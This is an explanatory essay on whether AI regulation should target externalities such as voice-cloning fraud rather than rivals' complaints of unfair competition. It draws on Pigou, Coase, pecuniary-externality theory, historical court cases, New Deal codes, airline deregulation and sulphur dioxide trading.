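# Regulating AI by Targeting Externalities Rather Than Competitive Fairness: The Principle and Its Limits

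## What an externality is, and three meanings of fair competition

One account of regulation holds that government should restrict a business when its activity imposes costs on outsiders, but not merely because its rivals find the competition unfair. Economists have argued over versions of this idea for about a century, mostly with factories, railways and farms in mind. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build and use AI systems now draw both kinds of complaint. Some people object that criminals use cloned voices to commit fraud, while others object that a machine does their work for less money.

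The principle can be read as a description, that governments restrict businesses mainly for the costs those businesses impose on outsiders, or as a prescription, that governments should do so. Every licensing law that kept newcomers out of a trade to benefit the people already in it is evidence against the description, but a defender of the prescription can reply that governments often regulate badly. Showing that governments do follow the principle would likewise give little support to the claim that they should. Their record still matters to anyone who wants them to adopt the principle, because a rule is a poorer guide if officials reliably bend it.

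### Externality and social cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not agree to it and that the activity's price leaves out. The word normally covers only direct effects. When a shop loses customers to a cheaper rival, the harm comes only through prices and sales, and economists classify it separately as a pecuniary externality. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, and called the harmful ones "uncharged disservices". His examples include factory smoke that dirties a town's washing, motor cars that wear out the roads, and one landowner's rabbits overrunning the land next door. Benefits can also go unpaid for. A lamp at a private door also lights the street, and scientific research often benefits people who did not fund it.

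Social cost is the producer's cost plus the cost outsiders bear. Suppose brickmakers in a town compete to sell bricks by the load. Demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of loads sold. Each load costs $20 to make. Its kiln smoke costs the neighbours another $20 in laundry, repairs and bad air, which the brickmakers don't pay. The social cost of a load is therefore $40.

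Competition pushes the price down to the brickmakers' own cost of $20, and at that price buyers take 80 loads. The 80th load is worth only $20 to its buyer, but making it costs $20 and reduces other people's comfort by another $20. Every load after the 60th is worth less than this $40 total, so the best output is 60. A tax of $20 a load raises the price to $40, and buyers then cut their purchases to 60 loads without anyone telling the brickmakers how much to produce.

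| | No tax | Tax of $20 | Tax of $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads sold | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Price to buyers | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Buyers' gain (value above the price paid) | $3,200 | $1,800 | $800 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Smoke damage | −$1,600 | −$1,200 | −$800 |
| Net value | $1,600 | $1,800 | $1,600 |

The $20 tax produces a net gain of $200. The neighbours avoid $400 of damage from the last 20 loads, and buyers give up loads that were worth $200 more to them than they cost to make. Although there is a gain overall, buyers end up $1,400 worse off, and the neighbours still live with $1,200 of smoke damage, for which they get no compensation unless the government passes the tax revenue on to them.

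Some smoke remains at the best output. Banning bricks would reduce the net value to zero, which is worse than leaving the kilns alone. The right-hand column shows that if officials estimate the damage at twice its true size and charge $40, the town is no better off than with no tax. These figures assume that sellers compete. Under a monopoly, the same $20 tax could make matters worse.

### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

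A tax equal to the external cost of an activity is called a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax. Pigou reasoned that buyer and seller cannot fix the problem by rewriting their contract, since the harm falls on somebody outside it. He thought the state could correct it, "if it so chooses", most obviously through taxes and subsidies. He saw a rough example in Britain's petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads. He did not think a tax was always enough. Where the interests of many neighbours affect one another, as in the layout of a town, he wanted an authority with power to limit the height and density of buildings.

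Four decades later, Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that taxes, orders to pay damages and bans from a district were not generally the right response. If bargaining costs nothing, the parties can reach a settlement themselves, and the outcome will be efficient whichever side the law favours.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm, where crops sell at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3 a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 beyond its other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to be rid of the third steer, so keeping it means giving up that $3. The herd is the same size under either rule, and the law changes only who pays whom. By bargaining, the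 two also find remedies that a tax on one party might miss, because harm takes two parties and either may have the cheaper way to avoid it. For instance, a fence that costs $9 a year becomes worth building at the fourth steer, when the annual loss reaches $10.

Such bargains do happen. The economist James Meade argued in 1952 that orchards feed other people's bees for nothing, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Steven Cheung and others later found that fruit growers and beekeepers had a working market all along. Growers and beekeepers can find each other and count the hives, and growers rent them for the season at around $145 a colony in the Pacific Northwest.

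Coase knew that most cases are harder. To make a bargain work, he wrote, people must find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that everyone keeps to it. Any of these steps can cost more than the bargain is worth. He accepted that government regulation might do better than the market or a private firm when smoke affects "a vast number of people".

Bargaining over the harm from voice-cloning software fails at nearly every item on Coase's list. Neither the company that built the model nor the future victims themselves yet know whom a fraudster will call next year using a relative's cloned voice. The developer that builds a model and the deployer that puts it in a product may be different firms, and the fraudster is a third party who will not negotiate. Even if the future victims could all meet, most would have too little at stake to bother bargaining.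 If the $400 of avoidable smoke damage in the brick market fell on 4,000 neighbours, each would save ten cents, and each would do better still by letting the others pay.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) observes that residents near data centres, creators whose work trains the models, workers whom AI replaces and people whose private data leaks are usually not the people who profit from AI. Their losses may not all be externalities in the strict sense. Bargaining is also possible in some of these cases. A publisher with a large archive can sell a licence to an AI developer, and some creators have begun to organise to negotiate together. Coase's reply is strongest where the parties are few and know one another, and much weaker where thousands of strangers each face a small risk.

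Government should not necessarily step in whenever bargaining fails. Coase pointed out that administration is expensive too, that officials are fallible and under political pressure, and that doing nothing is always an option. The Cato Institute article cites a stronger claim, made by the economist Carl Dahlman in 1979. Dahlman argued that if no bargain takes place, a bargain must cost more than it would bring, so the externality is already at its best attainable level. He is partly right, because if collecting the brick tax cost more than $200, the town should put up with the smoke. But his conclusion holds only if private agreement is the sole way to reduce the harm, and a tax on a dozen brickmakers needs no agreement among 4,000 neighbours. Whether the tax would cost less than the harm it prevents is a factual question that has to be settled case by case, which is roughly what Coase concluded.

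### Other market failures

Externalities belong to a larger family. A market failure is a condition under which voluntary trade leaves possible gains unrealised. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the manual by which British officials weigh spending proposals and regulations, lists four kinds besides externalities:

- public goods, such as flood defences, which private firms undersupply because they cannot charge everyone who benefits
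- market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow
- imperfect information, as when a lender cannot tell which borrowers are creditworthy
- co-ordination failure, when people would all gain by acting together and cannot arrange it

The manual treats equity between groups and places as a reason to act that is separate from market failure. American practice is similar. Executive Order 12866 directs federal agencies to identify the problem behind a new rule, including any failure of private markets. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), extends review under Order 12866 to historically independent regulators. OMB's guide to regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, lists externalities, market power and inadequate information as the main market failures.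 OMB withdrew a 2023 revision of the guide in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

These lists show that the principle can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, externalities are the only good reason to restrict a business. Price caps on a water monopoly would then have no justification. Neither would rules on labelling medicines, since a patient who buys a mislabelled drug is a party to the sale, or laws based on rights, such as bans on racial discrimination in hiring. On a more modest reading, external costs are a good reason to regulate, a rival's lost business is a bad one, and any other reason has to be justified separately. This reading is much easier to defend, but it settles fewer questions about when to regulate.

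### What people mean by fair competition

The other half of the principle concerns complaints of "unfair competition", a phrase that covers three different demands. The example of a town with a single bakery shows how they differ.

Protection of competitors means shielding firms or workers from loss to a rival. For example, a second baker applies for a licence, and the first asks the council to refuse it, arguing that the town cannot support two. The principle rejects this demand outright. The first baker's loss may be severe, and the council may have good reasons to help someone who has lost their livelihood. But the newcomer imposes no external cost that would justify refusing the licence, and refusal would put the burden of that help on everyone who wanted cheaper or better bread.

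Equal rules, often called a level playing field, mean that rivals who do the same thing face the same obligations. Suppose the council forbids the first bakery to load its vans before seven in the morning, because the noise wakes the street, but a gap in the by-law exempts the second. If the second bakery's vans wake people too, concern for outsiders and concern for equality both support closing the gap. If the second bakery has no houses near it, the same curfew would cost the baker money and protect nobody's sleep, so concern for outsiders gives no reason to impose it. Whether equality requires it depends on whether "the same thing" means the same product or the same harm, and firms that call for a level playing field do not always say which they mean. If an old rule protects nobody, repealing it for both bakeries would be just as equal as extending it to both.

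Open markets means that no firm can use its power to exclude rivals or dictate terms. Suppose the first baker owns the only flour mill within reach and refuses to sell to the second. The second baker closes, and the price of bread goes up. Townspeople who buy bread are worse off, but they are customers rather than outsiders, so the narrow reading of the principle doesn't cover their loss. The modest reading leaves room for a remedy on the ground of market power. A demand for open markets can be hard to tell apart from a plea for protection. A baker who complains that a rival's prices are too low may be facing a more efficient firm, or the rival may be selling below cost until the competition closes, planning to recover the losses through high prices afterwards. That plan works only if the rival can outlast the other bakery and then keep new ones away long enough to recover its losses, so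 those are the facts to look for.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deals mainly with open markets. It forbids rivals to fix prices, restrains dominant firms from shutting others out, and lets authorities block mergers that would create too much market power. It applies across most industries and, except for mergers, usually addresses past conduct. Regulation more often sets duties in advance for a particular activity, such as a limit on kiln smoke, and applies them however many firms compete. The two overlap where a single network is the cheapest way to serve everyone, as with water pipes. Breaking up the firm would then waste money, so a regulator controls its prices instead. But competition law can't be relied on to limit harms like kiln smoke, nor regulation to keep markets open. The brick market had vigorous competition from the start, which drove output up to 80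 loads.

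## Why losing customers to a rival is not treated as a harm

A baker who loses half the town's customers to a new bakery may lose more money than smoke from a kiln costs any of its neighbours. Economists still count only the smoke as an external cost, and classify the lost business as a pecuniary externality.

1. When a price falls, sellers lose on each unit what buyers gain, so the fall moves money around without destroying anything.
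2. If a rival takes over the trade at lower cost, the same goods use up less labour and material, and the rest is free for other uses.
3. Nobody outside the market bears a cost that the price leaves out.
4. Government should judge a restriction by its effect on everyone, including the buyers.

If all four steps hold, a government that blocks the rival gives up a larger gain to prevent a smaller loss. Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that can be false in a particular market, while step 4 is a moral judgement.

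Suppose an incumbent makes 100 units for $40 each and sells them at $50. An entrant makes the same product for $20 and sells it at $30. The incumbent would lose $10 a unit by matching that price, so it closes, and its customers buy their 100 units from the entrant.

| | Clean entrant | Entrant whose smoke costs neighbours $25 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Entrant | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
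| Incumbent | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Neighbours | $0 | −$2,500 |
| Net result | +$2,000 | −$500 |

The clean entrant's net gain of $2,000 equals the value of the resources saved, $20 on each of 100 units. The incumbent has lost $1,000, but the buyers now have that money.

Counting the smoke damage, each of the entrant's units costs society $45, more than the incumbent's $40. Buyers and the entrant still gain $3,000 between them, so neither has a reason to stop. A corrective tax of $25 a unit would raise the entrant's cost to $45, and the incumbent could keep its customers by charging slightly less than that. If the smoke did only $15 of damage a unit, the entrant could pay a $15 tax and still undercut the incumbent, and the town would gain $500. The incumbent initially faces the same $1,000 loss in every case, so officials can't use the size of that loss to decide whether to let the entrant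 in.

### The distinction in economics and in the courts

In a 1931 article on how costs change as an industry grows, the economist Jacob Viner distinguished pecuniary effects, such as growth bidding up the price of an input, from direct effects, where growth makes production itself harder for other firms. Scitovsky (1954) developed the distinction in *Two Concepts of External Economies*. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, credit Scitovsky with showing that pecuniary effects do not make a market inefficient, provided that everyone takes prices as given and markets are complete. Complete markets let people insure against any risk.

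Price changes can hurt people other than rivals. When newcomers to a town push up the price of housing, they hurt tenants and benefit homeowners. Volokh uses this example in *Externalities* to show the kind of effect that economists don't count as an externality.

English judges had made a similar distinction in 1410. Two masters of the grammar school at Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had been charging 40 pence or two shillings a child each quarter and could now get only 12 pence, according to the record in Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports. The masters lost the case. Justice Hankford said that damage can occur without legal injury, and he compared the school to a mill. A miller can sue a neighbour who stops the water from reaching the wheel, but not one who takes customers by opening a new mill, even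 though the water and the customers might be worth the same to the miller. Justice Hill added that another competent teacher was a charitable thing and a convenience to the people.

The judges had other grounds too. Chief Justice Thirning thought teaching was a spiritual matter outside the court's powers. The masters' lawyer pointed out that the owner of a market could already sue someone who set up a rival market nearby, and Hill answered that the schoolmasters held only a temporary office. Medieval law did protect some traders from competition, if they held a recognised right to the trade.

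Victorian judges went further in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1891. A group of shipowners in the China tea trade kept Mogul out of their association, cut their freight rates, and gave a 5% rebate to merchants who shipped only with them. Mogul sued for conspiracy. In the Court of Appeal in 1889, Lord Esher thought the group had gone "beyond the limits of fair competition", according to *Shipping Case*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The other two judges disagreed, and one of them, Lord Justice Bowen, described a "war of competition" in which the shipowners had meant no harm beyond what winning the tea trade required. The Lords agreed that Mogul had no right to sue, although most of them thought that the members could not have enforced the agreement against one another.

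The economic argument supports only part of that result. It explains why a shipping line should not collect damages merely because merchants preferred a cheaper one. But The Spectator described the issue as the right of shipowners to combine to secure "a monopoly of a carrying-trade". Merchants who lose their last alternative may pay more later. That complaint is about keeping markets open, and British competition law would now forbid such a cartel.

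The rule against compensating the losing rival has lasted better. Taxi companies in Chicago argued that the city had taken their property by letting Uber operate without taxi licences. *A Tale of Two Externalities* recounts that Judge Richard Posner rejected the claim because the companies had no property right in future profits. Econlib's *Do Externalities Matter for Economic Analysis* describes the general expectation in a market economy that owners can object to physical damage to their property, but not to a fall in what others will pay for it.

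### When the gains and losses do not cancel

The $2,000 gain depends on prices reflecting real costs. The incumbent in the example charges $10 more than its costs, so a producer with higher costs could undercut it. An entrant with costs of $45 might sell at $49. If the incumbent kept its price at $50, buyers would gain $100, the entrant would gain $400 and the incumbent would lose $1,000, a net loss of $500. Competition usually corrects this, because the incumbent can cut its price to $44, below the entrant's costs, and win the customers back.

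Idle workers are a more serious problem. Suppose half of the incumbent's $40 cost is wages, and its workers find no other work. They lose $2,000 in pay, which cancels the whole net gain if they place no value on the free time. The net gain included their labor as a saved resource, but nobody is using that labor. Anyone who models AI layoffs has to decide how long workers stay idle.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, made the most general case against step 1. They began with the usual two-part proof. First, the transfers cancel, because every seller's loss is some buyer's gain. Second, when a price changes slightly, people adjust what they buy and make, but these adjustments have almost no effect on their welfare, because the last unit each person bought was worth just what it cost. Greenwald and Stiglitz accepted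 both parts, then asked what else changes when prices change.

Their answer was anything that people care about but that no price covers, such as the average quality of goods that buyers can't inspect. They imagined a government that introduces a small tax and compensates every household for any loss. The money it has left over measures the net gain:

dR/dt = Π − B

Here R is the leftover revenue and t is the tax. Π is the change in firms' profits from shifts in things like average quality, and B is the extra money households need to offset those shifts. The pure price effects have dropped out of the equation. If Π and B are both zero, a small tax or subsidy brings no gain, although another measure, such as a quota, still might. If Π and B differ, some tax or subsidy could make everyone better off.

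Hiring shows how this happens. Suppose employers recruit from a common pool of workers and can't tell the able from the less able. If something pushes wages down, the able workers leave first because they have better alternatives. The average worker in the pool is then less productive, so every employer gets less for its money, and nobody who pushed wages down compensates employers for that loss. Greenwald and Stiglitz found that a small wage subsidy would help if it drew the able workers back.

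Insurance creates the same kind of problem. An insurer that can't observe how careful each customer is sets premiums based on average care, so each careless customer raises the premium for the rest. Greenwald and Stiglitz concluded that governments should subsidise goods that reduce insured losses, like fire extinguishers, and tax goods that increase them, like alcohol.

If no insurance is available, the transfers may cancel out in dollars but not in value, because a dollar matters more to someone having a bad year. Lee and Zeckhauser give an example in which two groups of producers make different goods, everyone wants both goods, and one group's good years are the other's bad years. Without insurance, each producer gives up some output in good years to have more in bad ones.

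The producers would all be better off if they each took slightly more risk. Expected utility, a measure of how well off people are after accounting for risk, would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106. When one group has a good year, its product becomes plentiful and cheap just as the other group is short of money, so the low price works as insurance. But no single producer can move the price, so none has a reason to take the extra risk. The gain is only about a tenth of one percent, and it comes from numbers chosen for illustration. The example proves that the inefficiency can exist, but it can't be used to estimate its size in a real economy.

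Lee and Zeckhauser pointed out that nobody insures people's earning ability or a business's profits, which is the insurance an incumbent would want against an entrant. A lack of credit can add to the damage. If the incumbent had pledged its factory as security for a loan to develop a sound new product, a fall in the factory's value might end both the loan and the product, and the entrant's customers would gain nothing from that further loss.

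So price effects can matter, but that doesn't mean the incumbent deserves protection. Greenwald and Stiglitz proposed taxes and subsidies aimed at the missing information or insurance, and a ban on entry would rarely be the right remedy. Officials also can't assume that markets always err in one direction, since producers take too much risk in Lee and Zeckhauser's second example. Greenwald and Stiglitz also left politics out of their analysis, and they acknowledged in a footnote that critics might therefore doubt whether the improvement was really possible. A presumption against counting a rival's loss remains, but someone can rebut it by identifying the missing market and a remedy that fits it.

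### People who are ruined and never agreed to compete

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to step 4 in *When Jack and Jill Make a Deal* (1992). Hausman wrote that price changes "can force people on pain of starvation to leave their homes", and found it hard to believe that this raises no question of justice. Hausman cited the economist Amartya Sen's work on famines, which found that people can starve while food is on sale nearby because they can no longer afford it.

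One defence is that the losers agreed to the risk. Friedrich Hayek argued that people who have "agreed to play the game" and profited from it must accept the results when they lose. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, tests this with the example of Ann, who makes her living selling apples until a company starts selling cheap pears next to her stall. Most people have to earn a living, so they can't simply decline to take part in markets. Ann could perhaps have switched to lemons, at some cost. But villagers beside a polluted river could also move away at some cost, and nobody would say that they agreed to be poisoned by staying. That comparison seems right, and it leaves little of the defence from consent. However, it applies to people, such as Mogul's sailors, rather than to companies like Mogul itself.

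Endörfer also denies that efficiency alone can excuse the pear company. Suppose Alice would pay $50 to break Bob's legs, and Bob would pay $60 to keep them whole. If Bob pays her $51 to leave him alone, both are better off than if she had broken them, yet the state should clearly protect Bob without making him pay. An economist could reply that allowing such bargains is inefficient, because it would soon lead some people to make threats and others to pay for guards. But most people would object to Alice before working out what the guards cost, because they think Bob has a right to his legs.

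Ann's case then depends on whether she has a right to her customers. Kogelmann and Carroll (2024), in *The Moral Status of Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that she can't have one. A moral right has to belong to everyone, so if Ann has a right to face no competition, the pear company has it too, and Ann violates it by running her stall. They accept that Ann is worse off, but they claim that a severe loss justifies coercion only if it also violates a right, because otherwise the state would have a reason to stop Taylor Swift from retiring and disappointing her fans.

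This is a good argument against a right to be free of rivals, but it doesn't work against a weaker right not to be left destitute, because everyone could hold that right at the same time. Claassen, in *Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016), would judge harm by a theory of people's basic interests, and having enough to live on is plausibly one of them. Kogelmann and Carroll reply that if Ann does have a right to employment, the state has the duty to provide it, not the pear company, which makes the issue one of compensation rather than regulation.

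### Compensation, promised and paid

Buyers and the clean entrant gain $3,000 between them, so they could pay the incumbent $1,000 in compensation and still be $2,000 ahead. Economists have often considered a change an improvement as long as the winners *could* compensate the losers.

Making the entrant pay the compensation would be a mistake, however. Consider an entrant with costs of $35 that sells at $39. It saves $500 in resources, but its profit is only $400, so charging it for the incumbent's $1,000 loss would keep it out. A charge for smoke, by contrast, keeps out only entrants whose smoke does more harm than they save in resources. This difference is a reason to fund compensation from general taxation, through unemployment benefits or retraining. Endörfer objects that taxpayers who had nothing to do with Ann's loss then pay as much towards it as the company and customers who caused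 it. They do, but most of them also buy things that competition has made cheaper.

Compensating the losers is harder in practice than in theory, because a government would need to know who lost, how much, and whether competition was the cause. Greenwald and Stiglitz said that one of the most telling criticisms of the standard compensation tests is that they neglect what governments can know. The taxes that fund compensation also change how people work and spend, so, as Stiglitz argued in *The Revolution of Information Economics*, a government can't in general settle efficiency first and fix the distribution afterwards. Hayek also noted, in a passage quoted at the start of Boudreaux's *Should Trade's 'Losers' Be Compensated?* (2022), that most changes of plan disappoint somebody and that the law can protect only some expectations.

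If nobody compensates the people who lose out, the $2,000 is still a real saving, but not everyone gains. Defenders of open entry can say that each person loses from some changes and gains from many others, so nearly everyone benefits over a lifetime. That is plausible for a shopkeeper who can find other work, but much less so for a 58-year-old whose only skill has lost its value and who may not live long enough for cheaper goods to make up the loss. Such a person has good reason to oppose the entrant, and an economist's appeal to compensation that never arrives does not remove it.

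Their opposition may be reasonable, but that doesn't make a ban the right policy. Blocking the clean entrant would save the incumbent $1,000 and cost everyone else $3,000. To prefer the ban, a government would have to value one dollar for the incumbent more than three dollars for anyone else. That isn't absurd if the incumbent is a family about to lose its home and each of 100 comfortable buyers saves $20. But a $1,000 payment would protect the family just as well and leave everyone else $2,000 better off than under a ban.

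## Whether governments have in fact regulated this way

Governments have often kept out cheaper rivals to protect the firms already in a trade, which counts against the principle as a description of what governments do. The largest American case ran from 1933 to 1935, when federal officials limited competition across most of the economy in the name of fair competition.

### The codes of fair competition

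President Franklin Roosevelt blamed the depth of the Great Depression on too much competition, which he thought had reduced spending by pushing down prices and wages. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, each industry could write a "code of fair competition" and submit it for his approval. An approved code bound every firm in the industry and exempted them from antitrust law. In exchange, Roosevelt required higher wages and collective bargaining with an independent union. By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries, which accounted for nearly 80% of private jobs outside farming (Cole and Ohanian, 2004, *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*).

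All the codes set a minimum wage, and most also limited competition between firms, usually through minimum prices. Some capped output or investment in new plant. Others required a firm to announce a price cut and then wait before making it, so that its rivals had time to dissuade it. In steel and in paper, the body running the code could reject any price low enough to "promote unfair competition", so a steelmaker that found a cheaper process could break the law by passing the saving on to its customers.

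New York's poultry trade had a code too. It set a 40-hour week, pay of at least 50 cents an hour, and a minimum number of workers for each slaughterhouse, based on its sales. It also barred butchers and shopkeepers from picking out individual birds, so they had to take a coop or half coop as it came, apart from the culls. Prosecutors charged the Schechter company with breaking the wage and hours rules and, in ten counts, with letting customers choose their chickens. Only a few counts concerned health, such as one for selling an unfit chicken.

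The U.S. Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) ended the codes. The justices ruled that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president, and that slaughtering chickens for local sale was outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. They noted that the Act never defined "fair competition". In the common law, "unfair competition" had mainly meant passing off one's goods as a rival's, a kind of fraud. The codes went far beyond that, covering whatever an industry proposed and the president approved. It was not the justices' role to decide whether the codes made economic sense.

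Comparing two coal industries gives a rough test of what the codes did. The bituminous industry agreed on a code in 1933, while anthracite owners and miners tried to negotiate one but failed. The table uses Cole and Ohanian's figures, with wages measured against their long-run trend and prices against those of consumer services.

| | Bituminous coal (code) | Anthracite coal (no code) |
|---|---|---|
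| Real wage, 1933 to 1934 | +22% | −7% |
| Price, February 1933 to June 1934 | +18% | −15% |
| Price, February 1933 to June 1939 | +10% | −22% |

Anthracite was mostly a household heating fuel and was already losing customers to oil and gas, so the code may not explain the whole gap. But wages also rose in all eleven manufacturing industries that Cole and Ohanian examined, by an average of 25% between February 1933 and June 1936.

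The price-fixing continued after the codes ended. In the year after the ruling, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from steel firms 257 times. Some bids were 50% above foreign prices, so he ordered German steel, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the steelmakers and their union.

It is harder to establish how much these policies reduced output. Cole and Ohanian built a model in which some industries may fix prices as long as they pay high wages, and workers who already have jobs in those industries push for pay that leaves others unemployed. In the model, the policies account for about 60% of the gap between actual output and its normal trend from 1934 to 1939. That figure includes the effects of the union law and the lax antitrust enforcement that followed the codes. Price-fixing by itself did little of the damage. With a quarter of industries fixing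 prices, output fell by 3% when workers had no bargaining power and by about 14% when they had strong bargaining power.

In *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, Eggertsson (2006) reached the opposite conclusion. In early 1933 interest rates were close to zero and prices were falling so fast that holding cash earned 10 to 15% a year in real terms, so few people wanted to borrow or invest. The codes led people to expect rising prices, which made borrowing cheaper in real terms and encouraged spending. In Eggertsson's model, output is about 25% higher than it would have been without the codes. If all prices could adjust instantly, the same policies would cut output by 8.5%.

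France provides some evidence on which model is closer to the truth. Its government raised private wages by 7 to 15% in 1936 and then limited the working week to 40 hours without loss of pay. Prices rose and real interest rates fell by about 40 percentage points. If Eggertsson's mechanism were strong, this should have set off a boom, but output stagnated. The 40-hour limit took effect at different times in different industries, and *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression* (Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland, 2015) uses the staggered dates to estimate that the limit immediately cut an industry's output by roughly 5%.

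This concerns a limit on hours, not a price code, so it doesn't settle the American case. Even if Eggertsson is right, his argument gives little support to firms that want protection from a rival, because his defence of the codes depends on collapsing prices and interest rates that can't go any lower. In ordinary times, such policies reduce output in his model too.

### Airline fares before and after 1978

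In 1938 Congress put the airlines under what became the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly each interstate route and at what fare. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and granted none.

The board had no power over flights within a single state, so travellers in California and Texas could compare fares it controlled with fares it did not. Airlines that flew only inside those states charged about half as much as the regulated carriers, filled more of their seats, and generally made money. Senate hearings in 1975 compared two routes of almost equal length. A flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which the board did not control, cost $18.75, while one from Chicago to Minneapolis, which it did, cost $38.89. Defenders of the board attributed California's low fares to good weather and unusually heavy traffic, but that explanation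 became less convincing after Southwest Airlines began to succeed with low fares in Texas.

Congress removed the controls on airline fares and routes in 1978. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Airline Deregulation* cites an estimate by the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston that fares were later 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, also reports that fares have dropped 44.9% in real terms since 1978, but that figure is a less useful measure of deregulation's effect because better aircraft would have made flying cheaper anyway.

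Deregulation shifted some of the airline industry's benefits from shareholders, whose risks regulation had limited, to customers, according to research published in 2025 and summarised by UCLA Anderson Review. Bet writes in *Competition in US Airline Markets* that most economists probably agree that passengers are better off than before 1978, but disagree about the state of competition now that four airlines control nearly 80% of the domestic market. Domestic airlines carried nearly 850 million passengers in 2025, and the GAO, Congress's auditor, notes concerns that mergers could raise fares and worsen service. Sitaraman (2025), a law professor, told a Senate committee that Congress should pass new laws to strengthen competition and improve access for smaller communities.

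These critics' concerns don't require bringing back the Civil Aeronautics Board. Its refusals to admit new airlines did nothing to keep markets open, and a government worried about four dominant airlines can use merger law. Congress also left safety regulation in place when it deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Safety regulation addresses an externality, since a crash can kill people on the ground who never bought a ticket. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and pilots while fares fell.

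### Why protection is popular with regulators

The economist George Stigler used the board's refusal to admit new firms as an example in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. Governments can give firms things they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against newcomers, and the industry can give politicians the votes and money they need. Economists now use the term regulatory capture for cases where a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

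The example of the clean entrant in the previous section shows why the firms tend to win. The incumbent has $1,000 at stake and will pay a lawyer $300 to attend the hearing. None of the 100 buyers will give up a day's work to save $20, and most will never know about the hearing.

Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. If the limits existed only to protect roads, the quality of a state's roads should explain them. He found that the limits also tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where the railways specialised in long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks.

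Stigler's theory does not easily explain airline deregulation in 1978, though, because most of the big airlines fought it and lost. One explanation is that they had little left to protect, since they could not compete on price and had spent their profits on extra flights with empty seats. But no one in 1971 could have predicted from Stigler's theory alone that Congress would soon abolish the board. Economists' evidence, a senator looking for a consumer issue and public anger about inflation all seem to have mattered.

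Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described a subtler pattern in 1983. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about the Baptists. This "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern makes it hard to sort laws into those that protect outsiders and those that protect firms, because one law can do both.

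American rules on sulphur from coal are a good example. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. Many power stations could reduce these emissions most simply by buying low-sulphur coal from western states. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, however, new plants had to remove a set percentage of the sulphur from their smoke. In practice, even plants burning fairly clean coal needed expensive equipment called scrubbers. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the rule to an alliance of environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, which lost much of its disadvantage once every new plant had to install a scrubber.

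The pollution did harm outsiders, but the rule also protected some producers from competition. Its design shows this, because a plant got no credit for reducing pollution by the cheaper method.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

In 1990, Congress took a different approach to the same pollutant by capping total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. The cap applied to the largest polluters from 1995 and to most others from 2000. The government issued allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. At the end of each year, a plant had to hand over one allowance for every ton its chimney monitors had recorded, and it could sell or save the rest.

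Suppose one plant can remove a ton of pollution for $100 and another for $500. If an allowance costs $300, the first plant removes an extra ton and sells its spare allowance to the second. Total pollution stays the same, and the two plants together save $400. The government doesn't need to know either plant's costs or choose between scrubbers and cleaner coal.

The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reported in 2013 that power stations' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though electricity generation from coal grew by a quarter. An earlier study by Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills put the annual cost at about $3 billion by 2010 and the annual benefits at about $122 billion. Instruments measured the emissions, but the benefits are an estimate, based mostly on the value of deaths avoided because people breathed in fewer fine particles.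 That estimate depends on how many deaths those particles cause and what a longer life is worth. Even if the study overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still be about four times the cost.

Emissions would have fallen somewhat without the programme, because railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship western coal to eastern plants. Trading also had a flaw, because a ton of emissions counted the same wherever a plant released it. Ron Chan and colleagues found in 2018 that trading had shifted emissions towards the more densely populated East. They estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard, but that health damage was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had stuck to its own allowances. A tax that varied with the number of people downwind would have been closer to Pigou's idea.

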